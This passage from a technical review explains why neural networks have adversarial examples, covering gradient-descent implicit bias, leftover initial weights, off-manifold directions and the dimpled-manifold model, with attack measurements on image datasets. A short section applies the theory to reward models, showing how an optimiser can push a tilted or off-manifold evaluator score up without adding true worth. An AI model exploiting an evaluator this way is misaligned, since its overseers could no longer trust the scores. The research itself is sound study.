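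Rescaling makes the penalty ineffective because a small weight on a rescaled pixel can correspond to a large weight on the original. If a pixel varies by only 0.001, rescaling multiplies it by 1,000, so a weight of 1 on the rescaled pixel is a weight of 1,000 on the original. A penalty on weights limits tilting only if distances in the space where it applies match distances between images. The later layers of a deep network work on heavily transformed inputs, so an ordinary weight penalty there isn't guaranteed to limit tilting.

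These results also show that the three types are hard to apply to real images, because telling type 1 from type 2 requires knowing the most accurate boundary and its angle, which nobody knows. Tanay and Griffin attribute the preprocessed classifiers' weakness to overfitting, but test error alone could not have shown this, since accuracy had improved slightly.

They suspected that deep networks suffer from type 2, through some non-linear equivalent of tilting, mainly because the attacks look alike. That is weak evidence. They also admitted that they did not know how to regularise deep networks effectively, or whether it was possible. If overfitting were the whole cause, unlimited training data should eliminate adversarial examples, but Gilmer and colleagues' network with two hidden layers still had them on the sphere task.

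### What gradient descent prefers

Overfitting need not be the cause if training itself favours vulnerable solutions. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved that it does for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, under strong assumptions about the data. They built on a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, further training with the logistic loss makes its weights grow without limit, but their proportions settle down. In the limit they satisfy the first-order conditions for a minimum of this problem:

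minimise ½‖θ‖², subject to yᵢ·N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example i,

where θ contains all the network's weights and thresholds, N is its output and the label yᵢ is 1 or −1. The network thus tends towards small parameters that still give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.

For a linear classifier, the smallest such weights give the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest example. With a hidden layer, small parameters and a distant boundary can conflict. Vardi and colleagues illustrate this with d training points, each of length √d and lying on its own coordinate axis, with half of them in each class. With d = 784, the points have length 28 and lie about 40 apart. Two networks, each with one hidden unit per point, classify them all correctly:

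| | Robust network | Vulnerable network |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of unit j | 2xⱼ/d | xⱼ/d |
| Threshold term of each unit | −1 | 0 |
| Score on every training point | 1 or −1, as labelled | 1 or −1, as labelled |
| Squared length of θ | 1,572 | 785 |
| Effect of a small change | none shorter than 14 flips the answer | one of length 2.8 flips it |

In the robust network, the threshold keeps each unit inactive unless the input is close to that unit's point, so a small change affects only one unit. The vulnerable network drops the thresholds to use fewer parameters. Every unit is then close to activating on every point, and a change that slightly shifts all 392 units of the opposite class at once has a combined effect large enough to reverse the classification. This is the same mechanism as in the linear explanation, except that the many small contributions come from hidden units.

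The theorem covers every solution that gradient flow can converge to, whatever the network's width or starting weights, provided that the network learns to classify every training example correctly. It assumes that the training points all have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another, and that neither class is too rare. The number of points, m, must also be at most about d/3 divided by the largest absolute inner product between any two points. Under these conditions, a single perturbation of length on the order of √(d/m), added to the points in one class and subtracted from those in the other, flips the network's classification of every training point. Yet some sufficiently wide network withstands any perturbation of length up to a fixed fraction of √d.

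These assumptions exclude large datasets, and the theorem covers only training points. In simulations with up to d^1.5 random points, one short change still flipped at least 92% of the points, and widening the network from 100 to 8,000 units made no noticeable difference. But the labels were random, so the networks had no real pattern to learn.

### Classes made of many clusters

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to networks that generalise. Their data form k clusters, each labelled 1 or −1, with random noise around its centre. The centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles, and k cannot be too large. The training set can be much larger than the input dimension. Gradient flow then leads to a network that classifies new inputs almost perfectly, but a change of length on the order of √(d/k) flips its prediction on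 nearly all of them. Another network of the same type is just as accurate and withstands changes of length up to √d/8.

When the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example is both accurate and robust on the same training set, so scarce data cannot be the reason the network is vulnerable. The harmful change is also the same for every input, apart from its sign, and depends only on the positions and labels of the cluster centres. Networks trained on separate samples of the same data are therefore vulnerable to the same change, which would explain why Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on different halves of MNIST.

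The direction of this change is the sum of the cluster centres labelled 1 minus the sum of those labelled −1. If the two classes have equally many clusters, this is exactly the direction of the line between the class averages, so an attack on the trained network follows the direction that defines the *nearest-centroid* classifier. The deviation angle is then practically zero. These adversarial inputs are type 0 in Tanay and Griffin's scheme, and neither tilting nor overfitting causes them.

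These adversarial examples arise because averaging the clusters in each class brings the classes closer together. With ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, any two centres are about 78 apart. The averages of two classes of five clusters each are only 35 apart, so a boundary midway between them lies within 17.5 of each. Tanay and Griffin blamed types 0 and 1 on the limited expressiveness of linear models. A network with hidden units is expressive enough to treat each cluster separately, but gradient descent does not lead to that solution here.

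Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, showed how this happens during training. Starting from small random weights, every hidden unit that favours a class comes to point towards the average of that class's cluster centres. Their proof covers ordinary gradient descent over a finite number of steps, but it requires exactly perpendicular centres and, for k clusters, a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as k¹⁰. In a simulation with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions, far fewer than k¹⁰, the hidden units still averaged the centres.

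When Li and colleagues trained the network to name the cluster instead of the class, each unit learned a single centre, and the resulting two-class classifier was provably within a constant factor of the best robustness the data allow. They then trained ResNet-18, a standard deep image network, either to sort MNIST digits into odd and even or to name the digit, and ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on ten labels resisted attacks on the two-class task better than those trained on two. More detailed labels don't fully solve the problem, since ordinary ten-class networks on these datasets are still easy to fool.

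Changing the hidden units can have the same effect as changing the labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied K perpendicular clusters with centres of length 1. A classifier built on class averages can be fooled by changes of about 1/√K, or 0.1 with 100 clusters, while one built on individual centres withstands changes up to about 0.71. The two limits coincide when each class has one cluster. Min and Vidal replaced the ReLU with a version that responds much more weakly when an input is not well aligned with a unit's weights, which discourages units from pointing between clusters. They conjectured that gradient flow would then find the individual centres, and their experiments agreed. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that on data of this kind such a network reaches the best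 possible robustness without training on attacks. The vulnerability in these proofs comes from combining gradient descent, ordinary ReLU units and coarse labels, and changing one of the three can remove it.

Training for longer is less promising. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, analysed a network with two hidden units trained on two points, −1 and 1. Gradient descent moves this network's threshold towards 0, the most robust position, but after t steps the remaining distance is proportional to 1/ln t for almost every starting point. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved this only for the two-unit network, but they think larger networks are unlikely to be faster.

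All of these proofs concern shallow networks and artificial clusters of data. Photographs of cats and dogs do not form perpendicular clusters of equal length, and nobody has shown that averaging explains most of the weakness of a large modern network. The proofs do show that training can miss a robust solution even when one exists.

### Which types could better training remove?

Regularisation can remove type 2, provided it limits sensitivity to changes in the actual input. Choosing its strength by test accuracy is not enough, as the whitened digits showed. Type 1 remains as long as developers maximise accuracy, because removing the extra tilt from a linear classifier also causes more errors on ordinary inputs. They can train for a different goal instead. In linear models, gradient descent on attacked inputs tends towards the boundary with the widest margin against those attacks, a result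 that *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) refines.

Type 0 depends on the classes themselves. Two mirror-image classes have none of it, while classes made of many scattered clusters have a lot, unless the network learns to tell the clusters apart. This could matter for reward models, which often learn from judgements of which of two answers is better. These judgements use the same coarse label for computer code, medical advice and poetry. If good answers of different kinds formed separate clusters, the theory would predict that the model bases its score on their average, and more detailed judgements might make that score harder to exploit. None of these papers tested this on a reward model.

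A learned evaluator can be tilted in the same way. If true worth depends only on x, the score 0.0175x + z still separates good ordinary inputs from bad ones almost perfectly. But a given change in z raises the score 57 times as much as the same change in x, so an optimiser that can change both will mostly increase z, which adds no true worth.

Removing the tilt does not eliminate overscored inputs either. The robust network in Vardi and colleagues' example withstands every change shorter than 14 to its 784 training points. But multiplying one of the positive points by 100 raises its score from 1 to 199, because the unit assigned to that point responds more strongly the further the input moves in the point's direction.

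## Off-manifold inputs: directions that training never constrains

Decision boundaries tilt along directions in which the data vary a little. In most directions, real data barely vary at all, so the training examples do little to constrain how a network behaves along them. According to the off-manifold hypothesis, training fixes a network's behaviour on the data manifold, and adversarial changes work by moving inputs off it.

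The corner pixels of MNIST digits are a simple case. They are always black (0), so multiplying one by its weight gives 0 whatever the weight is. Training therefore never changes the weight from its random starting value, and the weight affects the classifier's output only when an attacker brightens the corner.

### Leftover weights in a linear model

The same thing happens in every direction at right angles to the data. Suppose gradient descent trains a linear model with score w·x. At step t it takes a training input xₜ and computes gₜ, the rate at which the loss changes with the score. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is then gₜxₜ. After T steps with learning rate η, the weights are

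w_T = w₀ − η(g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + g_T x_T).

Training only adds multiples of training inputs to the starting weights w₀. If a direction v is at right angles to every training input, then v·xₜ = 0 at every step, so the weight along v is the same after training as before (v·w_T = v·w₀).

Suppose a logistic classifier has 3,072 inputs, the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and all its training images lie in a flat 20-dimensional subspace. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, their component at right angles to the subspace has a length of about 0.02 × √3,052, or 1.1. Gradients from the training images don't change this component. Moving an image a distance of 2.7 in the opposite direction to it therefore lowers the score by 3, which reduces the classifier's confidence from 95% to about 50%. Spread over the image, that is a change of about 0.05 per input value.

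A million more images from the same 20 dimensions would leave the length at 1.1. The hypothesis differs in this respect from overfitting, which more data should fix. Only images that vary in new directions can shorten it, and the effect is slow, since data spanning 1,000 dimensions would still leave a length of 0.91.

Weight decay helps. It multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ sets its strength. Training on the data restores the weights that the task needs but not the leftover ones, which keep shrinking. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the length of the leftover weight vector falls from 1.1 to 0.67 after 10,000 steps and to 0.007 after 100,000. Starting a linear model with all its weights at zero avoids the problem altogether, but a ReLU network started this way would never begin to learn.

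Real images lie only approximately in a low-dimensional linear subspace. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, found that 216 principal components account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10, and 153 for 95% of the variance in MNIST. Most of the remaining directions have small but nonzero variance. Gradient descent corrects the weights along these directions at a speed proportional to the variance, so for photographs, training often does constrain them, but very slowly. If the data vary along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.001, halving the leftover weight takes millions of steps at a learning rate of 0.1.

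### Networks with a hidden layer

Melamed and colleagues extended the argument to ReLU networks with one hidden layer of m units. They train only the hidden units' weights, using gradient descent, and fix each unit's output weight at 1/√m or −1/√m. The data lie in a linear subspace of a d-dimensional input space, with ℓ dimensions orthogonal to it. Every update to a hidden unit is a multiple of a training input, so each unit keeps the part of its initial weights that is orthogonal to the subspace.

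If k units are active on an input in the subspace, the part of the input gradient that points out of the subspace very probably has a length of at least √(kℓ/(2md)). With half the units active and the dimensions of the example above, this lower bound is about 0.5, regardless of the number of training examples.

A steep gradient does not guarantee that a short change will flip the answer, because units switch on and off along the way, so Melamed and colleagues constructed a change that provably flips it. Its direction is the sum of the leftover weights of the units that lower the output, minus the sum for the units that raise it. Moving an input in this direction strengthens the units that lower the output without strengthening the others, and moving it the opposite way does the reverse. The same direction therefore works for every input in the subspace, and the distance required depends on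 the network's score for the input, not on the size of the image.

Unlike Vardi and colleagues' theorem about nearly perpendicular training points, this result sets no limit on the number of training examples and also covers new inputs. But it does limit the size of the network, because the proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which in the example allows at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues regard this limit as a weakness of their proof technique.

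They also proved that smaller starting weights and regularisation both reduce the gradient out of the subspace. That gradient is at most β√(2kℓ/m), where β is the standard deviation of the starting weights, so the bound shrinks in proportion to β. Regularisation multiplies the bound by (1 − ηλ)^T, as weight decay does in the linear model. To test smaller starting weights, they trained three-layer networks on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, then attacked 200 points. Shrinking the first layer's starting weights made the networks harder to fool with unrestricted attacks and with attacks at right angles to the data, but had almost no effect on attacks within the 32 dimensions.

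Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, proved a related result for ReLU networks of this kind. A larger gap between the dimensions of the input space and the data does not affect accuracy on ordinary inputs, but it makes the network more vulnerable to changes that move an input outside the dimensions the data occupies.

A curved manifold is harder to analyse. A circle has one dimension but spans a plane, and a direction that leaves the circle at one point runs along it at another. Data on a curved sheet can likewise span far more dimensions than the sheet has, so there may be no direction at right angles to all the data. Melamed and colleagues left this case as an open problem.

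Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, found something similar by measuring how a network's final weights respond to small changes in its starting weights. In a large set of directions, training left these changes almost intact. The changes had virtually no effect on the network's output for ordinary inputs, but they did affect its output for inputs far from those. The structure they found depended on the training inputs and hardly at all on the labels, as one would expect if the inputs determine which weights can change. Because the effect appeared far from ordinary inputs, it is better evidence about inputs that a learned evaluator scores too highly than about imperceptible changes to photographs.

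### Leftover weights do not explain transfer

Szegedy and colleagues' attacks transferred between networks trained on different images, and Goodfellow and colleagues' attacks transferred between networks of different designs. Attacks that rely on leftover weights should fail on other networks, because two networks with separate random starts have unrelated leftover weights. In 3,052 dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the change that moved one linear model's score by 3 would typically move another's by only about 0.05.

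Averaging models should also weaken such attacks. The leftover weights of twelve independent linear models partly cancel, so their average has a leftover length of 0.32 instead of 1.1. But Goodfellow and colleagues found that an ensemble of twelve networks was about as easy to fool as a single one. Their attack was large enough that a threefold reduction might not have shown up, so this result is weaker evidence than transfer.

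People who design transferable attacks hold a compatible view. *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) treats the off-manifold part of an attack as specific to the network used to compute it. Its method suppresses that part with simple operations, such as resizing the image or reducing the number of brightness levels, so that the attack works better on unknown networks. Leftover weights can make a network vulnerable, but weaknesses that many networks share must come from the data or from how networks learn from it.

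### A tube with the full dimension of the input space

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, argued for the off-manifold hypothesis in a way that does not depend on leftover weights and also covers curved manifolds. To withstand every change of length up to ε, a classifier must be right throughout the tube of points within ε of the data manifold. This tube has the full dimension of the input space, however few dimensions the manifold has, just as a tube around a one-dimensional thread has three dimensions. A classifier can therefore be right everywhere on the manifold and wrong in much of the tube.

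Adversarial training is meant to fill the tube by making the classifier correct in a ball around each training example. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell calculated how much of the tube such balls can cover. In one of their test cases, two parallel two-dimensional square sheets, each 20 units wide, lie 2 units apart in a space of d dimensions. Covering each sheet with balls of radius 1 takes a grid of 225 training points, whatever the value of d. With d = 500, however, their formula implies that these balls fill at most 0.7% of the tube of radius 1. Filling the whole tube would take nearly 32,000 balls per sheet.

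When they trained networks on attacks of length 1 on this task, shorter attacks still succeeded and became easier to find as the codimension rose. Increasing the training set from 450 points to 6,498 helped mainly at low codimension.

But a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, made no errors on the same task at any codimension or attack size tested. With d = 500, there are 498 directions at right angles to the sheets. Moving in 497 of them increases the squared distance to every training point by the same amount, so the closest point stays the closest. Only the remaining direction, towards the other sheet, can change the answer, and it is the one that distinguishes the classes. On MNIST, an attack designed for nearest neighbours did fool this classifier, but the altered digits began to look like digits of another class.

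High codimension therefore allows errors but doesn't cause them by itself. Whether they occur depends on how a learning method extends its answers beyond the data. Nearest neighbours ignores directions in which the classes don't differ, while a linear model can keep its random initial weights in those directions, so its output changes when an input moves along them.

### Do attacks actually leave the manifold?

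Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also trained networks to separate two concentric circles. In codimension 500, 93% of the changes found by the fast gradient sign method pointed within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle. This is weak support for the hypothesis, because the circle occupies only one of 501 dimensions at any point, so almost any random direction would be that close to perpendicular. In codimension 1, where few random directions would be, the figure was 88%. But there the perpendicular direction also leads from one circle to the other, so even an attack on a perfect classifier would follow it.

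Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured the distance between adversarial images and the manifold. They built a dataset called FONTS by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Because they had generated the images, they could search directly for the point on the manifold closest to an adversarial image. That point was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. On EMNIST, a larger collection in the style of MNIST, they approximated the manifold around each image by the flat subspace through its 50 nearest neighbours and got the same result.

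A random direction in 784 dimensions has about 97% of its length outside any given 50-dimensional subspace. The measurements therefore show that attacks do not favour the manifold, but not that they avoid it more than random directions do.

Stutz and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to expect attacks to leave the manifold. If a network has learned its task well, its loss is close to zero everywhere on the manifold near an ordinary image. The loss then does not change along the manifold, so its gradient must be perpendicular to the manifold, and an attack that follows the gradient leaves the manifold immediately. The argument works for curved manifolds and any training method, but it does not establish how steep the gradient is.

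*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) tested this more directly by comparing attacks confined to an estimated manifold with attacks confined to the directions off it. The off-manifold attacks needed much smaller changes, only slightly larger than those of unrestricted attacks. Part of this gap is expected, because Fawzi and colleagues' formula predicts that any search confined to a few dimensions will need larger changes. The on-manifold changes were visually meaningful. For instance, a change that turned a plane into a bird had recognisable features of a bird. The 2021 paper also proposes that decision boundaries stay close to the manifold and form shallow dimples around the training images.

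### Adversarial inputs on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial inputs on the manifold, which is the main evidence against the hypothesis as a complete explanation. For real images, they had to approximate the manifold with a generative model, a network that learns to produce images like those in its training set. They trained a separate model for each class. In each one, an encoder compressed an image into a code of ten numbers, and a decoder turned any such code into an image of that class.

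To attack a picture of a 5, they encoded it and adjusted each number in the code by at most 0.3, searching for a combination that made the classifier mislabel the decoded image. Since the decoder had learned only from 5s, the result should still be a 5. Such inputs were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial inputs, but they existed in all four datasets. The changes were visible and meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover.

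Stutz and colleagues claim that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary generalisation errors, mistakes that a large enough test set would contain. This is partly true by definition, because the data distribution can produce any input on the manifold. To test the claim, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images, with five networks at each size. As test error fell, on-manifold attacks succeeded less often. Attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 succeeded about as often at every training-set size, except against networks that had trained on attacks. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, the average size of the change required led to the same conclusion, so the result is probably not just due to 0.3 being a large change.

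The link between on-manifold attacks and test error was weaker for Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, where the generative model was less accurate. In other datasets, some decoded images were visibly wrong, such as a misshapen A, so some "on-manifold" inputs were not on the manifold.

Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, found a similar division when trying to predict a network's accuracy on new images from the distance between inputs and its decision boundary. Distances measured only along an approximation of the data manifold generally predicted accuracy better than distances measured in any direction. This fits the view that ordinary accuracy depends on the boundary's position along the manifold and reveals little about its position elsewhere.

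*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* cites Stutz and colleagues' results as proof that leaving the manifold cannot be the whole explanation. Its own theory, based on the size of the region that a network accepts as belonging to a class, covers adversarial inputs both on and off the manifold. An attack can also move along the manifold and then off it. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (2022) divides the risk from attacks into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it, but needs an extra term for these combined attacks. The term covers inputs that are safe from either movement alone but have a neighbour on the manifold that is vulnerable to a perpendicular move.

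Generative models have improved greatly since 2018. *NatADiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model, which creates images by gradually removing noise, and steers it towards the region where two classes meet. The resulting images look natural, resemble the errors that classifiers make on real photographs, and transfer well between classifiers. We would expect such transfer if the errors reflect how classifiers treat real images rather than the random initialization of one classifier. However, in tests on 12 pairs of classes, the images formed clusters between the two classes in a classifier's internal representation. Some may contain elements of both classes, so people might also find them hard to label. *NatADiff* is an attack method and does not repeat the experiment with training sets of different sizes, so the evidence that on-manifold errors shrink with test error still comes mainly from small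 images and older generative models.

### Correcting behaviour off the manifold

Labelled examples from off the manifold might fix a network's behaviour there, even if more ordinary data cannot. The easiest way to get them is to add random noise to training images and keep their labels. In linear regression with a squared-error loss, adding noise of variance s² to every input has the same average effect as adding the penalty s²‖w‖² to the loss, so it shrinks leftover weights in unconstrained directions much as weight decay does.

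Training with random noise does little to protect deep networks from adversarial attacks. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained convolutional networks to tell pairs of CIFAR-10 classes apart. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each test image that was vulnerable to attack, with changes up to twice as large as the smallest successful attack. Only 0.17% of these images were ever misclassified, so noisy training examples almost never produce the errors that a network needs to correct. Training with even large random noise barely reduced the networks' vulnerability and considerably reduced their accuracy.

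Adversarial training chooses its off-manifold examples by searching for the network's errors, which works better but requires more data. On FONTS, Stutz and colleagues needed roughly one and a half to two times as many training images to match the accuracy of ordinary training. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) argues that adversarial training can also give the network too little training on the manifold itself, because the search concentrates on off-manifold directions.

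Limiting a network's sensitivity to its input during training can also make the network robust off the manifold. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, studied networks trained with a penalty on the input gradient, on adversarial examples, or with a method that averages predictions over noisy copies of the input. All were more robust off the manifold than on it. They also prove that an ideal classifier, one that always gives the correct probabilities, has this property. Having many spare dimensions therefore doesn't make off-manifold weakness unavoidable.

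Another approach is to replace each input with the closest image that a generative model can produce before classifying it. This removes off-manifold inputs, but it doesn't fix any errors the classifier makes on the images the model can produce. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recounts how researchers broke a defence based on a generative model by searching among such images.

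### An optimiser free to leave the manifold

Whether off-manifold errors matter depends on how the inputs are chosen. *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment* (2026) assumes that inputs far from the manifold have a negligible probability of occurring. Its proof bounds their contribution to the total risk by that probability times the largest possible loss. The assumption is reasonable for a classifier that sorts ordinary photographs, but it fails for an evaluator whose score guides an optimiser, because the optimiser determines which inputs the evaluator receives and may repeatedly return to the same rare region.

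Suppose the linear model with 3,072 inputs scores images, and an optimiser starts from uniform grey and sets every pixel to whichever extreme increases the leftover weights' contribution to the score. Those weights alone then add about 24 points, eight times the change that took the classifier from 95% confidence to 50%. Weight decay would reduce this gain, as would training on labelled examples of the images the optimiser finds, but training on more images from the same 20 dimensions would not, however many were added.

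Engineers could instead confine the optimiser to the manifold, for example by letting it choose only among ordinary candidates. It could then exploit only on-manifold errors, which become rarer as test error falls. But Gilmer and colleagues' searches along the inner sphere showed that these errors may take a very long time to disappear.

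## The dimpled manifold: a boundary that clings to the data

If leftover weights cause adversarial examples, a network's behaviour off the data manifold is an accident of its random initialization. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021, revised 2022), Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel give training a larger role. They argue that training first pulls the decision boundary close to the whole data manifold, then bends it slightly around the training examples. The boundary ends up lying almost on top of the data, with shallow dimples that leave each example on its correct side.

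### A plane with dimples

Suppose inputs have three coordinates and all real data lie in the plane z = 0. Cats sit at x = 0, 2, 4 and so on, and guacamole (the paper's other class) at x = 1, 3, 5 and so on. The nearest member of the other class is then always a distance of 1 away. Most people would picture the boundary as a row of vertical walls at x = 0.5, 1.5 and so on. A dimpled boundary instead follows

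z = −0.05 · cos(πx),

and the classifier answers "cat" above it and "guacamole" below it. The boundary dips to −0.05 under each cat, rises to 0.05 over each guacamole, and crosses the plane exactly where the walls would stand. The two classifiers agree on every input in the plane, so both are perfectly accurate and no test set from the plane can tell them apart. But lowering a cat by just over 0.05 makes the dimpled classifier answer "guacamole". That step is 20 times shorter than the distance to the nearest real guacamole, and ten times shorter than the 0.5 it would take to reach a wall.

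This boundary crosses the plane at an angle of about 9 degrees. In the gap between one cat and its neighbour, it looks like a flat boundary tilted 81 degrees from the vertical, much as Tanay and Griffin described. Over longer distances, the two accounts differ. A flat boundary crosses the plane along a single straight line, so it cannot separate classes that alternate, and it gets further from the data with distance from that line. With a tilt of 81 degrees, an input 10 units from the line is 1.6 from the boundary. The dimpled boundary bends back after each crossing and stays within 0.05 of the plane everywhere.

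The model also suggests that the change that turns a cat into "guacamole" doesn't look green because the shortest route to the boundary is at right angles to the directions in which real images differ. A typical unit vector at right angles to the manifold has entries of around 1/√n, or 0.0026 for an ImageNet photograph, which looks like static. But an appendix to the same paper gives a second reason for the static. Under the maximum norm, an attack enlarges even the least important pixel changes to the full ε, whereas under a Euclidean limit the changes are concentrated around the object's outline.

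### Why training might press the boundary against the data

Suppose an untrained network's boundary passes well above the data in some region, so the network labels all the images there "guacamole". Training pushes the boundary down at the cats, which are mislabelled, and largely leaves it alone at the guacamole, which is already labelled correctly. Where the boundary starts below the data, the guacamole is mislabelled and training pulls the boundary up. In both cases, training moves the boundary towards the data. Shamir and colleagues compare the boundary to a thin sheet of soft metal that many small hammer blows press against the manifold. They call this the clinging phase and expect it to be fast. In the slower dimpling phase, further training pushes the boundary past the individual examples.

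They also claim that networks develop steep slopes at right angles to the manifold because this makes training easier. Near the plane, a score that is positive for cats can be written as g(x) + a·z, where g is the score on the plane, a is the vertical slope and z is the height above the plane. The boundary lies |g|/a from the plane. In the example, g is cos(πx) and a is 20. A steep slope lets the network classify every example correctly with shallow dimples and gentle bends. Limiting the slope would force the boundary to bend more sharply, so Shamir and colleagues think robust networks are harder to train and therefore less accurate.

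They observed both phases while training a network with one hidden layer of 4,000 units for 200 epochs (passes through the training data). The data lay on a line inside a square or in the plane z = 0.5 inside a cube. The boundary moved close to the line or plane within a few epochs, and dimples formed later. *A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* reports a similar three-dimensional test, in which two classes in a plane meet along a sine curve. Neither ordinary nor adversarial training made the boundary a vertical wall, but training against changes perpendicular to the plane came close.

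Training changes a hidden unit's weight on z because every input is at z = 0.5. If the plane were at z = 0, as in the case that Melamed and colleagues later analysed, that weight would keep its starting value, and training could not steepen the vertical slope to make the data easier to fit. Dimples can therefore form around flat data through the origin without the reason that Shamir and colleagues propose.

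*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) treats the 2021 model as an empirical observation and looks for the cause on the manifold itself. It connects vulnerability to how well the classes can be separated on the manifold and to ill-conditioning, the uneven speed of training along directions in which the data vary by very different amounts.

### Distance to the boundary during training

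Nobody can draw the boundary of a network with thousands of inputs, so Shamir and colleagues measured its average distance from test images. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, this distance fell quickly over the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. The distance was already small at the start of training, because a random boundary in a high-dimensional space is likely to pass close to the data.

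An earlier study, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020), found a different time course. It tracked the distance to the decision boundary for 1,000 random training images and 1,000 random test images from Fashion-MNIST over 40 epochs. It estimated this distance with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps to the linear boundary. Images were very close to the boundary before training, and the average distance jumped after the first epoch. The distance then fell, fastest in the early epochs but still noticeably in the late ones, when training and test errors were already low.

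The expression |g|/a helps reconcile the two curves. An untrained network gives almost the same score to everything, so g is close to zero and the boundary is close to every image, even though the network has learned nothing about the manifold. If the first epoch raises the scores faster than the slope, the distance to the boundary grows, and if the slope later catches up, the distance shrinks. So a falling distance is consistent with the boundary clinging to the data but doesn't establish that it does.

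Mickisch and colleagues could not explain the long decline in distance to the boundary. Overfitting did not explain it, because test error was still improving while the distance shrank. A lack of capacity did not explain it either, because adversarial training kept the boundary much further away with the same architecture. They did find something like dimpling. Misclassified images lay much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and most errors in one epoch had also been errors in the epoch before. They suggested that the loss pulls the boundary towards these images until it passes them, leaving them correctly classified by a tiny margin. However, the distance for correctly classified images fell by more than these newly correct images could account for.

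### Attacks on and off an approximate manifold

For real images, Shamir and colleagues had to estimate where the manifold lies, so they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs the image from it. They nudged each number in the code and recorded how the reconstruction changed. These changes span a flat subspace that approximates the manifold around the image. For CIFAR-10 they trained the autoencoder only on planes and cars, and for ImageNet only on goldfish and white sharks.

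They attacked each image three times, once without restriction, once within the subspace and once at right angles to it. The table gives the average Euclidean length of the change that fooled the classifier. The row for a random subspace uses Fawzi and colleagues' formula, √(n/k), where n is the number of input dimensions and k the number in the subspace.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
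| Input dimensions (n) | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Subspace dimensions (k) | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Unrestricted attack | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.149 |
| Off-manifold attack | 1.05 | 0.305 | 0.152 |
| On-manifold attack | 3.68 | 1.87 | 0.849 |
| On-manifold divided by unrestricted | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| Expected for a random subspace | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Average distance from an image to its reconstruction | 2.1 | 7.9 | 38.8 |

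Adversarial perturbations restricted to the manifold were four to six times as long as unrestricted ones, but restricting them to a random subspace with the same number of dimensions would have given much the same result. The gap is larger than a random subspace would produce only on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it is about half as large.

The on-manifold part of the unrestricted attacks made up about 27% of their length on MNIST and 18% on the other two datasets, against 14%, 20% and 15% for random vectors. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that the MNIST attacks leaned towards the manifold more than chance would predict, and suggest that the digits are simple enough for a linear classifier. They put more weight on their finding that the on-manifold part produced only 8%, 4% and 2% of an attack's effect on the score. But if the score is nearly linear and the attack follows its gradient, each part's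 share of the effect is the square of its share of the length, which gives 7%, 3% and 3%. The small effect therefore follows from the lengths and adds little further evidence.

All of this is consistent with the model, but a boundary with a random orientation would produce nearly the same numbers. The three-dimensional experiments are better evidence that the orientation isn't random, because a random direction in three dimensions lies mostly in the plane.

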